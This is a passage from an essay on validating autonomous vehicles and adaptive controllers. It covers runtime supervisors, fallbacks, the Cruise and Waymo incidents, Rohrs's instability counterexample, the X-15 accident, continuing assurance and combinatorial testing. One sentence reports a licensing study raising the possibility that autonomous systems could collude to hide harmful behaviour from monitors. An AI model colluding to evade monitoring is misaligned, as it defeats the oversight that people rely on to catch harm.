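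The hybrid design reduces the work of validation because engineers can prove properties of its decisions and focus their tests on perception. Its advocates claim only this benefit. Sifakis and Harel know of no full application of the best-known layered design beyond modest demonstrations, and they regard simulation and testing as the only feasible way to validate a complete autonomous system.

### How a supervisor works

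Engineers traditionally protect a machine by listing what can go wrong and designing a remedy for each item. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for automated vehicles, grouped into nine categories. They doubt that anyone can provide a separate remedy for each, or that such a list is ever complete. They propose monitoring the controller while it runs instead.

1. The controller, which nobody has to trust, sends out a command. It can be of any type, including a neural network.
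2. A checker compares what the controller is doing with a short list of essential properties, such as "the vehicle can stop before it reaches the obstacle ahead".
3. If a property fails, a switch disconnects the controller and connects the fallback, a simpler system that keeps the vehicle safe while providing some minimal service.
4. When the checker finds that the controller has recovered, the switch gives control back.

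An older arrangement called Simplex, as Sifakis and Harel describe it, leaves out the last step and shuts the system down in a safe state. To argue that either version is safe, engineers have to show that the checker, the switch and the fallback work, and that the listed properties are enough to prevent harm, but they no longer have to cover everything the controller might do. If they can write the properties in a suitable formal logic, existing software can generate the checker from them.

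Ashby described a simple ancestor of the checker, which he called a vetoer. It keeps a machine moving until it reaches one of a chosen set of states, so the machine seems to search for a good state and stay there. In his example of a telephone exchange, a selector tries one line after another and stops at the first free one. It needs only one bit of information about each line, "engaged" or "disengaged", however the free lines are arranged. A car cannot search this way because some of the states it would try are collisions, so its checker has to veto an action before it happens.

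How long before is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a shuttle's brakes take effect half a second after the checker intervenes, and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v, in metres per second, it needs

0.5v + v²/10

metres to stop. At 36 km/h, which is 10 metres per second, that is 15 metres. At 72 km/h it is 50 metres. If the checker's sensor can detect a stationary obstacle reliably at only 40 metres, then the supervisor works up to about 64 km/h and not beyond.

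The supervisor is therefore adequate partly because the operational design domain limits the shuttle's speed. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stands still and the road is dry. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of the shuttle when it is travelling at 36 km/h, it cannot stop in time even if the supervisor works perfectly.

### Where one fallback is enough

A supervisor with a single fallback has the least possible variety of response, 0 bits. Whether that is enough depends on k, the number of disturbances that lead to the same outcome under one response. Suppose the supervisor might have to step in in 1,000 situations. With one response, the law gives a minimum of 1,000/k outcomes. If braking to a standstill ends all those situations in the same way, k is 1,000 and the minimum is one outcome, so the system absorbs all 9.97 bits of variety.

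A car on a quiet street comes close to this, but an aircraft in flight does not, because it cannot stop. The closest it can come to stopping is to hold its altitude and heading.

| Trouble in the car | Result of braking to a halt | Trouble in the aircraft | Result of holding height and heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | parked safely | Camera fails | flies on safely |
| Software crashes | parked safely | High ground ahead | hits the ground |
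| Unreadable road sign | parked safely | Engine fails | loses speed and stalls |
| Road blocked | parked safely | Fuel is low | runs out of fuel |

The car's column has k = 4 and one outcome. The aircraft's column has k = 1 and four outcomes, only one of which is acceptable. To deal with all four, the aircraft's supervisor would also need to climb, glide and divert to another airfield, and to select the right response.

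Designers have some influence over k. A few light aircraft carry a parachute large enough for the whole aircraft, so many emergencies can be handled with the same slow descent if the aircraft is high enough. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and wait for instructions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that has sunk below its permitted depth and can rise again. They add that the vehicle must not endanger other vessels in this mode, so even these fallbacks need a check on what else is nearby.

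The car's k also depends on its surroundings. Stopping is a poor response on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and it was wrong for the shuttle with a bus close behind it. An operator can keep k high by choosing slow streets without level crossings, so restricting the domain helps the fallback as well as the controller. An operator who extends the domain to motorways therefore has to validate the fallback again.

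### The Cruise collision

A system with more than one fallback can do harm by choosing the wrong one, as happened in a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the woman underneath it about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

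The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the companies' boards, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024 with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the vehicle pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to clear the lane. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

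The choice can be written as a small table.

| Situation after the impact | Stay where it is | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Light knock from the side | blocks a lane | acceptable |
| Person under the vehicle | acceptable | drags the person |

The system had enough variety, because it had an acceptable response for each row, but it lacked reliable information about which row it was in. The pull-over served as a fallback, although it came from the driving software and not from a separate supervisor.

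If a blocked lane had counted as acceptable, staying put would have been right in both rows, and the software would not have needed to tell them apart. Pulling over was a sensible addition, because stopped vehicles obstruct traffic and others may run into them. But this second fallback was useful only if the vehicle could make a distinction that the first did not require. The simpler design would have been safer in this case but might not have been on a motorway, so the right number of fallbacks depends on the domain.

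### People as supervisors

Many designs use a person as the fallback. Sifakis and Harel call level 3 driving automation "a very risky idea". At this level, the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. The driver needs the information and time to understand the situation, and must receive the car in a state that a person can control.

People often have too little time to take over from a machine safely. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car, which covers almost a kilometre in that time at 100 km/h. They also point out that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them, and lose their skill without practice. Requests to take over usually come in difficult circumstances. Someone who misunderstands what the machine is doing may even override it when it is behaving safely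 and make matters worse. The Tempe safety driver is a well-known example of failing to watch, but a more conscientious person would still have had some of these problems.

Remote helpers do not have to watch constantly. When the vehicle is unsure, it slows or stops and sends a question to someone in an office, who may be responsible for many vehicles. This is economical, but the helpers have limited channel capacity. Ashby describes an ecologist in the same position, who can choose which outbreaks to fight but cannot fight them all.

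A company can reach the limit quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 40 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes a helper one minute.

| | Ordinary day | Tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle per hour | 2 | 20 |
| Minutes of help needed per hour | 80 | 800 |
| Helpers needed | 2 | 14 |

Eighty minutes of work per hour requires 1.33 helpers, so two are enough, although a vehicle will sometimes have to wait when several need help at once. During the surge, the work requires 13.3 helpers, so the company needs at least 14.

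Suppose there are still only two helpers. Together they can help two vehicles a minute, so each of the 40 vehicles gets help once every 20 minutes. If a vehicle can drive for about three minutes before it needs help again, it spends one minute being helped and the other 16 waiting. At any moment, about 32 of the 40 vehicles are stopped in the road, waiting for help. This happens even though the vehicles and helpers are all working properly and each stop is safe on its own.

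Something similar happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo reported a few days later that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

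This account comes from an interested party, and we cannot tell from the number of successful crossings how many vehicles waited or for how long. But the account describes the same mechanism as the example. The vehicles had a suitable response to a dark signal, but the channel that confirmed it had too little capacity.

The staffing calculation for an ordinary day assumes that vehicles get into difficulty independently. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects them all at once, so a company that plans for average demand will have too few helpers when one happens. One expensive remedy is to hire 14 people to wait for a rare surge.

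Ashby's idea of a constraint suggests a simpler remedy. If 40 vehicles all send queries about dark signals, those queries have much less variety than 40 unrelated ones would, and one message to the whole fleet could answer most of them. Waymo announced a similar update, which would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The remedy works for surges that have one recognisable cause. Someone also has to be sure that the common answer is right, because a wrong one would reach every vehicle at once.

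### Must a supervisor match what it supervises?

A supervisor can have fewer responses than the controller it oversees wherever a fallback has a large k. A shuttle's controller may use thousands of combinations of steering and speed, while its supervisor needs only "carry on" and "stop", so it passes on a single bit at each check. For responses, this contradicts the argument about a regress of supervisors, according to which whatever oversees a complex controller has to be as complex as the controller.

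The hard part is sorting every situation the vehicle can meet into the correct one of two groups. The boundary between them may be simple or very complicated. A radar and a few lines of code can largely determine whether something solid is within 15 metres. It is much harder to determine whether a person is lying under the vehicle, or whether the vehicle has left its operational design domain. A checker for questions like these may need a neural network trained on images, which engineers then have to validate. The regress then returns in the supervisor's perception, even though its list of responses stays short.

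A supervisor also helps less if it fails on the same occasions as the controller. Suppose the controller misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the supervisor misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss about one obstacle in 100,000. If they use the same camera and the supervisor misses everything the controller misses, both miss one in 1,000 and the supervisor adds nothing. A separate sensor of a different type may therefore help more than a more sophisticated supervisor.

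False alarms limit how cautious a supervisor can be. Suppose one journey in 1,000 becomes dangerous, and a supervisor catches 99 per cent of the dangers but also intervenes in 1 per cent of the safe journeys. In 1,000 journeys it will stop the vehicle about ten times needlessly and about once because of real danger. A needless stop is a nuisance on an empty side street but a hazard in fast traffic. The designers of the Tempe test vehicle suppressed its emergency braking because they were concerned about false alarms. A supervisor can be much simpler than the controller it monitors only where danger is easy to recognise and an unnecessary stop does little harm.

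## The case for controllers that learn and assurance that continues after release

A restricted domain and a supervisor both help a controller whose responses are fixed. A designer can also build a controller that learns new responses during use. It may then cope with disturbances that nobody listed, but the tests its makers ran before release apply to an earlier version of it. People who favour learning controllers therefore usually want the makers to keep collecting evidence for as long as the system is in use.

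### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby finished the homeostat in March 1948. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units and put a pivoted magnet on top of each. The position of each magnet set an electric current that ran to the other units, so pushing one magnet moved the others, which in turn affected the first. With some connections between the units, the magnets returned to their central positions after a push, but with others they swung to the ends of their ranges and stayed there.

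The machine could change its own connections.

1. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position gave the unit a different response to an incoming current, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers.
2. While a magnet stayed near its centre, its switch did not move.
3. If a magnet stayed too far out, a relay moved its switch to the next position.
4. The switches went on stepping until the magnets returned to their centres, and then nothing moved them further.

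Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, or 18.6 bits. Ashby did not work out in advance which ones were stable. He could reverse a connection or join two magnets so that they moved together, and the machine would search until it found a combination that was stable under the new arrangement. He called such a system ultrastable. It has a fast feedback loop, through which the magnets steady one another, and a slow one, which changes the wiring when the fast loop fails.

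The homeostat kept no record of its searches, so if Ashby restored the original connection, the machine might have to search again for a combination it had already used.

### How a small designer can obtain a large regulator

Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with a chapter on amplifying regulation. His law rules out direct amplification, because a regulator cannot supply more variety than it has. But a designer can still build a machine that gets the rest of its variety from somewhere else. Ashby gives the example of a kitten, whose genes provide an ability to learn and a tendency to play, rather than the details of how to catch a mouse. The kitten learns those details from mice.

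The bath with twelve amounts of cooling and four heater settings shows how much less a designer has to specify when the controller can learn. Only one of the 4¹² possible rules always keeps the water between 34°C and 37°C. To write that rule down, the designer has to choose among four settings twelve times, which takes 24 bits. She could instead tell the controller to try another setting the next time the same disturbance occurs if the temperature ends outside the limits, and otherwise to keep the one it has. That instruction would be the same length for twelve thousand disturbances.

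If the controller never repeats a setting that failed, it fails on average 1.5 times per disturbance, or 18 times in all, before it has learned the complete rule. The controller gets the 24 bits from the bath, because every unacceptable temperature rules out a setting. This is consistent with the law. The finished controller matches its four responses correctly to the twelve disturbances, but the designer did not have to know which response suits which disturbance.

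The method works only if the controller can tell the twelve disturbances apart, each occurs several times, someone has set the limits correctly, and the failures are tolerable. Eighteen baths at the wrong temperature do little harm, but a vehicle that learned to avoid pedestrians this way would injure or kill people. Its designers can let it make those mistakes in a simulator, but it then learns the simulator's table, which may differ from the road's.

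### Enough variety now, and enough later

*Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) extends Ashby's law, which people usually apply to a single moment, to cover change over time. Kant argues for training and testing AI agents in Factorio, a computer game about building automated factories. In his version of the law, a system stays viable if it can handle the disturbances in its environment at every moment. It should gain new abilities before it needs them and, because maintaining variety uses resources, drop those it no longer needs.

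Suppose a bath is subject to four kinds of disturbance in summer and four different kinds in winter, and each needs its own response. A fixed controller must have eight responses all year. A controller that switches between seasons needs only four at a time, but it also needs a way to predict when the season will change. The homeostat would change only after the first winter disturbance had destabilized it. Kant wants systems to adapt in advance, which requires a forecast, and nobody can forecast the particular disturbances that an open environment has not yet produced.

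His condition is also stricter than Ashby's, because a controller with four summer responses has enough variety for winter but may still fail on every winter disturbance.

Kant offers an argument and a diagram, not an experiment, but his criticism of tests is useful. A benchmark that ends when an agent delivers its design cannot show whether the agent would keep the design working as conditions changed. He proposes that researchers change the goals or introduce failures partway through a game to measure how well a system adapts, which fixed tasks do not measure.

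### What tests before release assume

The usual methods of verification and validation assume that a system will respond to the same input in the same way throughout its life. Engineers choose inputs like those the system will receive in use, observe the outputs, and infer that it will behave similarly after release. Apart from wear, such a system changes only when someone repairs or modifies it. Engineers then know it has changed and can decide which tests to repeat.

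A controller that learns in use can change without anyone modifying it. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, warns that such a system is unlikely to keep the performance and limitations it had when first certified. It concludes that most learning systems will need continuous certification.

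Many systems that people call "learning" do not have this problem. The makers of an automated car may train a neural network and then fix its parameters before release. The released network does not learn, so a test result from January still describes it in December, although the roads may have changed. The makers may later train a new version on records from the road and send it to every car. The learning then happens at the company, and each version stays fixed until the next update. Waymo planned an update of this kind after the San Francisco power cut.

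Other systems fall between the two. An assistant with fixed parameters may save notes about earlier tasks and use them later. This changes its behaviour, so for a tester it belongs with the systems that learn in use.

It is tempting to conclude that evidence from before release is worthless for any system that learns in use. This goes too far. Let θ stand for everything the controller has learned so far and x for what it senses. A learning controller then consists of two rules:

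response = f(θ, x)

new θ = g(θ, x, outcome)

The values in θ change, but f and g may stay the same for the system's whole life. Engineers can therefore try to prove, before release, that outcomes will stay acceptable for every sequence of inputs. A single proof can cover every sequence, as the algebra did for the one-line controller. Control theorists produced such proofs for adaptive controllers in the late 1970s.

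### Rohrs's counterexample

The proofs concerned controllers that adjust a few parameters while they run. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that some of these controllers became unstable when the system they controlled differed slightly from the designer's model.

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Here the designer believes that its output y follows the input u according to

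dy/dt = −y + 2u.

If u stays constant, y approaches 2u and covers most of the distance within a couple of seconds. Engineers write this plant as 2/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The actual plant also has a component 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which reacts within a fraction of a second and hardly affects slow signals, so a designer could easily leave it out of the model.

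The controller receives a command r and applies

u = k·r − K·y.

It compares the output with that of a reference model, which represents how the designer wants the plant to respond. The difference is the error e. The controller then adjusts its two gains continuously:

rate of change of k = −r·e

rate of change of K = y·e

If the output is positive and too high, for example, K rises and the controller pushes back harder.

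On the designer's model, a high K is harmless. The output obeys dy/dt = −(1 + 2K)y + 2k·r, so a larger K only makes it settle faster. With the additional component, the stability of the loop at fixed gains depends on the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0.

A standard test for equations of this form shows that the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, so K must stay below about 17. At that limit, the loop oscillates at √259 = 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second.

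Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations with safe values, K = 0.65 and k = 1.14. They tried different commands and added different disturbances to the plant's output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable throughout |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable after several minutes |
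| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable after a much longer time |

The runs at 16.1 radians a second failed because the actual plant lags half a cycle behind its input at that frequency. A correction meant to oppose the error arrives when the error has changed sign, and so reinforces it. Adjusting the gains amplifies signals at this frequency more and more strongly, until the oscillation sustains itself. In the first run, the oscillation began to grow rapidly while K and k were still well inside the range that would have been safe for a controller with fixed gains.

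The last run failed more quietly. With a command of zero, the reference model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output. The rate of change of K is then the output squared, which is never negative, and K can only rise. A constant disturbance d leaves an output of d/(1 + 2K), which gives

rate of change of K = d²/(1 + 2K)².

For d = 3, a rough calculation that ignores the fast dynamics gives the following values.

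| Time (seconds) | K | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 171 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 551 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 798 | 17 | 0.09 |

The error shrinks to a fifteenth of its original size as the controller approaches instability, so anyone who judged the controller by its output would think it was improving. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to bring K to its limit, so a tester who watched for a working day would see nothing wrong.

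The counterexample is consistent with the proofs, which assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, a number that determines how quickly its response falls at high frequencies. The relative degree is 1 in the designer's model but 3 in the actual plant, so the assumption was false. A false assumption is one of the two ways a verified system can fail. Rohrs and colleagues argue that this assumption is always false for physical equipment, because every real plant has fast dynamics that nobody has modelled.

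In a commentary the journal printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, explained that a constant command gives the controller too little information to determine its gains. If the output only has to settle at the commanded value, any gains with k = K + 0.5 will do, so K = 1 with k = 1.5 works as well as K = 10 with k = 10.5. Small disturbances then push the gains along this line. A varying command can single out one pair of gains. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", so a designer who cannot count on a varying command can add small test signals, or switch off the adaptation when the input carries too little information.

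Rohrs and colleagues accept that varying the commands helps, but warn that the commands must vary mainly at low frequencies because fast variation causes the other kind of instability. They recommend using the existing algorithms only with a backup controller or some other safeguard.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew almost 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces worked by deflecting air, so the effect of moving them depended on the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost nothing at the top of a flight to 1,889 pounds per square foot (about 90 kilopascals) lower down. If the pressure rises tenfold, a controller has to cut its gain to about a tenth to keep the aircraft's response the same.

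Only the third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, to make this adjustment. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely to appear. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise, so the system stayed close to instability throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the third aircraft at least as highly as the other two, which had fixed gains, and its advantage was clearest during re-entry.

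On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls as the aircraft climbed through 85,000 feet (26 km). The pilot, Michael Adams, switched to backup systems, but the aircraft slowly drifted off its heading. At its peak of 266,000 feet (81 km), it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It kept turning and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet (36 km), but the aircraft was now in an inverted dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate continuously and did not bring the aircraft out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet (20 km), killing Adams.

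Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a model of the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted, held a heading about 15 degrees off for a while, then left its planned path and spun. The adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin or the unusually large wing-rocking manoeuvre before the drift.

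They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same failure. Their article *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) returns to the accident with a controller that combines adaptation with gains scheduled for different flight conditions and accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces.

The simulation makes it plausible that a sudden loss of control effectiveness caused the MH-96 to fail, but it does not establish that such a loss occurred, because the 80 per cent figure is an assumption. The comparison also favours the modern controller, because its designers had provided for this kind of failure by including a term for lost effectiveness in its equations. Dydek and colleagues claim that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence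 for that.

The adaptive controller was also only one of several causes. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical anomaly in an experiment aboard the aircraft, and lists the controller as a contributor. The accident board concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It recommended a heading display for the control room, where nobody had been able to see that the aircraft was pointing the wrong way.

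In Ashby's terms, several channels carried too little information. The MH-96 adapted to oscillations, but its gain adjustment received no direct signal that a control surface had weakened or that the aircraft was flying sideways. Adaptation gave the controller more possible settings, but not all the information it needed to select among them well. The accident is weak evidence against adaptive control in general, and NASA later drew on the X-15's design when developing an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket.

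### Limiting what may change

A designer can keep a learning controller within a range that engineers have checked. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection, which stops a gain from moving past a fixed boundary. They prove that this keeps a controller robust against unmodelled dynamics if the plant is linear, does not change with time, and has a state that can be measured completely.

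A cap of 10 on K would have stopped the slow drift in Rohrs's last simulation below the actual limit of 17. But choosing a safe cap requires knowing roughly where the limit is. If the additional component had been half as fast, the limit would have been about 9.6, and a cap of 10 would have been too high. The designer needs only a rough idea of what the model leaves out, not a complete model, but that idea is still an assumption about the plant that someone has to check.

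Checking each permitted setting separately does not show that a learning controller is safe. In Rohrs's first simulation, the system became unstable even though each pair of gains it had passed through would have been safe if held fixed. The movement between settings caused the instability. The proof by Matsutani and colleagues matters because it covers the controller while it is adapting. No comparable proof exists for most large neural networks.

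Limits also remove some of the variety that learning was meant to supply. On the X-15, a gain that suited thin air would have been dangerous in dense air, so a fixed range of gains would have been too wide at low altitude or too narrow at high altitude. The range has to change with the flight condition, so the system depends on measuring that condition correctly.

### Testing every update

For systems that stay fixed between updates, the obvious remedy is to test each version before release. Engineers can save time by repeating only the tests that a change could affect, if they can tell which those are. They often can in conventional software, because a programmer edited a known part of the code. But training can alter every parameter in a neural network at once, so a version that recognises cyclists better may have become worse at recognising prams.

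Using the same tests repeatedly also weakens them. Suppose developers train twenty versions of a controller, each of which fails in 1 per cent of situations, and try them all on the same hundred scenarios. Each version has a 37 per cent chance of passing every scenario. If the versions fail in unrelated situations, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score, and the developers may release it although it is no better than the others. A learning system repeatedly tested on the same scenarios may also learn to do well on them without improving in use. Testers need fresh scenarios that the developers have not seen.

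A controller that never stops changing can't be retested after every change. If it adjusts its gains ten times a second, it goes through 36,000 versions in an hour. In a fleet where each vehicle learns separately, a thousand vehicles soon have a thousand different controllers. The makers could let the vehicles learn for a month without acting on what they have learned, then combine the results, test them and release them together. The controllers would then stay fixed between updates, which makes them much easier to validate, but a vehicle that meets a new disturbance would have to wait for the next update to get a new response.

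Some systems engineers also worry that testing a learning system may change it irreversibly. This is a problem for a machine that wears out or stores what it learns in its physical parts. If the controller is software, testers can copy it, test the copy and delete the copy afterwards.

### Licensing by accumulated evidence

Tate and colleagues propose that authorities license autonomous systems based on evidence. A licence may restrict a system to certain missions and environments, much as an operational design domain does.

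Tate and colleagues regard testing alone as incomplete evidence, so they also want mathematical methods that examine how a system reaches its decisions, repeated simulations of its behaviour when chance plays a part, and monitors that can switch to a safer controller. They raise the possibility that a group of autonomous systems could collude to hide harmful behaviour from the monitors.

Licensing suits a system whose abilities people can discover only gradually. An authority might let a delivery robot work in one building, then on a campus, then on public pavements. Societies treat human drivers, who also go on learning after their test, in a similar way. But an examiner can assume that a human driver has many abilities the test does not cover, such as recognising a child in an unfamiliar costume. A machine with the same test score may lack that ability.

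The evidence must also concern the system that will operate under the licence. The third X-15 had made 64 flights before the fatal one, and an authority that counted successful flights would have had good reason to renew the aircraft's licence. None of those flights had shown how the MH-96 would handle the combination of failures on the fatal flight. Rohrs's last simulation is a worse case, because the error falls as the danger grows. An authority that extended the licence whenever the error fell would extend it several times before the controller became unstable.

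### Assurance while the system runs

The remaining proposal is for the system to check its own evidence. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) suggest that a learning system should work out how far its changes have weakened the original verification and respond, for instance by warning its users that it has become less reliable. It would need a record of its requirements and the evidence for each one. They point to "dynamic assurance cases", which keep this information up to date after release, as a step towards such a system.

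The approach can work well if engineers know which quantity to watch. In the slow drift, K passes 10 after about 171 seconds and reaches its limit after about 798 seconds. An alarm at 10 would leave more than ten minutes to switch off the adaptation, even though the output looks normal. The same monitor would have been useless in Rohrs's first simulation, where the gains stayed in their safe range until the oscillation began. That case needs a monitor that checks for growing oscillations, like the one in the MH-96.

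Detecting a problem is also easier than deciding what to do about it. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The vehicle could brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether, but the monitor provides no basis for choosing. They add that existing methods do not reliably distinguish a system that has left its operating conditions from one whose model of those conditions is wrong.

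Continuing assurance is also useful for systems that do not learn. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026) covers complex systems in general. However, much of the evidence after release comes from accidents and near misses. An assurance team that relies on this evidence is like Ashby's thermostat, which reacts only after the temperature has begun to change. The team can prevent the second accident of a given kind but not the first, so it also needs measurements, such as the value of K, that change before the outcome does.

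Leahy and colleagues imagine a more ambitious system that runs new simulations and tests on itself whenever it changes. They acknowledge that somebody would then have to verify the part that does the testing. That task is manageable if the testing part stays fixed while the controller learns, because engineers can examine it once, before release. If the testing part also learns what to test and which results to accept, engineers again have to verify something that changes after release. The controller and the testing part could then drift together, as the gains did in Rohrs's simulation, while the controller continues to pass its tests.

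## How much of the environment a test programme has to cover

Twelve trials are enough to check the larger bath's controller if it has no memory, but nobody can try every case on a public road. If a sample is enough, the number of possible cases matters much less than it seems to people who believe that the law rules out full validation. They tend to assume that tests must cover every case.

### Trying every combination

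Suppose engineers describe a vehicle's surroundings with 30 factors, such as the weather, the road surface and the behaviour of the car ahead, and allow each factor 5 values. There are 5³⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁰, which is a variety of about 70 bits. A simulator that ran a million tests a second would need about 30 million years to try them all.

Narrowing the domain greatly reduces the number of tests. If the operational design domain fixes 15 of the factors, about 3 × 10¹⁰ combinations remain, and the same simulator could test them all in eight and a half hours. But realistic simulations of a whole vehicle are much slower. At one test a second, the smaller programme would still take almost a thousand years.

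Even then, the tests would cover everything on the engineers' list but not every possible environment, because each of the list's five values for rain stands for many different showers.

### Testing a few factors at a time

Most faults probably do not depend on all 30 factors at once. If a car brakes too late whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, any test with those two values can reveal the fault, whatever the other 28 factors are. In combinatorial testing, testers therefore choose a set of tests in which every combination of two values, or of three or four, appears at least once.

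With three factors that have two values each, four of the eight possible tests cover every pair.

| Test | Weather | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | quiet |
| 2 | dry | night | busy |
| 3 | rain | day | busy |
| 4 | rain | night | quiet |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. But no test has rain, night and busy traffic together, so this set would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

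The 30 factors form 435 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 10,875 combinations to cover. Each test sets all 30 factors and so covers 435 combinations, one for each pair. Covering them all therefore takes at least 10,875/435 = 25 tests.

| Factors taken together | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,875 | 25 |
| 3 | 507,500 | 125 |
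| 4 | about 17 million | 625 |
| 6 | about 9.3 billion | 15,625 |
| all 30 | about 9 × 10²⁰ | about 9 × 10²⁰ |

Real test sets are larger than the minimum because some combinations inevitably appear more than once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest allowing for two or three times the minimum number of tests.

Random testing is a serious alternative to a designed set of tests. A random test has a 1 in 625 chance of triggering a fault that needs four particular values, so 1,875 random tests have about a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. Testers would need about 12,000 random tests for the same chance of including all 17 million combinations of four values. A designed set is smaller and is certain to include them all, but the time it saves is modest compared with 30 million years.

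Kuhn and colleagues used records of software failures to investigate how many factors must combine to trigger a fault. They analysed 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in 109 recalls of medical devices. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six.

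Later work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports the same limit. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. If that held for every system, tests that covered every combination of values for any six variables would be as good as exhaustive testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but says it does not guarantee finding every defect.

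The records may understate the number of factors involved in failures. The medical study covered 342 recalls, but 233 lacked enough information to count the conditions. Engineers are less likely to diagnose a failure that requires eight conditions at once, so such failures may be more common among the missing cases. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*, found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors. Some of those factors are indirect, and combinatorial tests find the bug only if those factors happen to be present during testing.

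Tests can also miss a failure that depends on only one factor if they leave out the value that triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as such a failure, triggered by a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4 had reached. A test set that covered every combination of six Ariane 4 values would have missed it.

### Whether the rule extends to perception and learning

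Kuhn and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to other kinds of software. Their method works best when each input has a few discrete values, and they warned that it may be less effective for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. A vehicle has continuous inputs, such as speed and distance, and much of what happens on a road depends on the order of events.

The system in their evidence most like an intelligent controller is the Remote Agent, a program that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of the planning bugs that its testers classed as correctness or convergence problems, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The testers did not try larger combinations, so the study does not show whether testing combinations of six inputs would have been enough.

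Most software faults depend on few factors, probably because programmers write conditions such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2" and seldom write one with ten parts. There is reason to expect learned perception to behave differently, because training produces no such list of conditions. A neural network may combine thousands of pixel values in every decision, and a fault may depend on a texture for which the engineers have no name.

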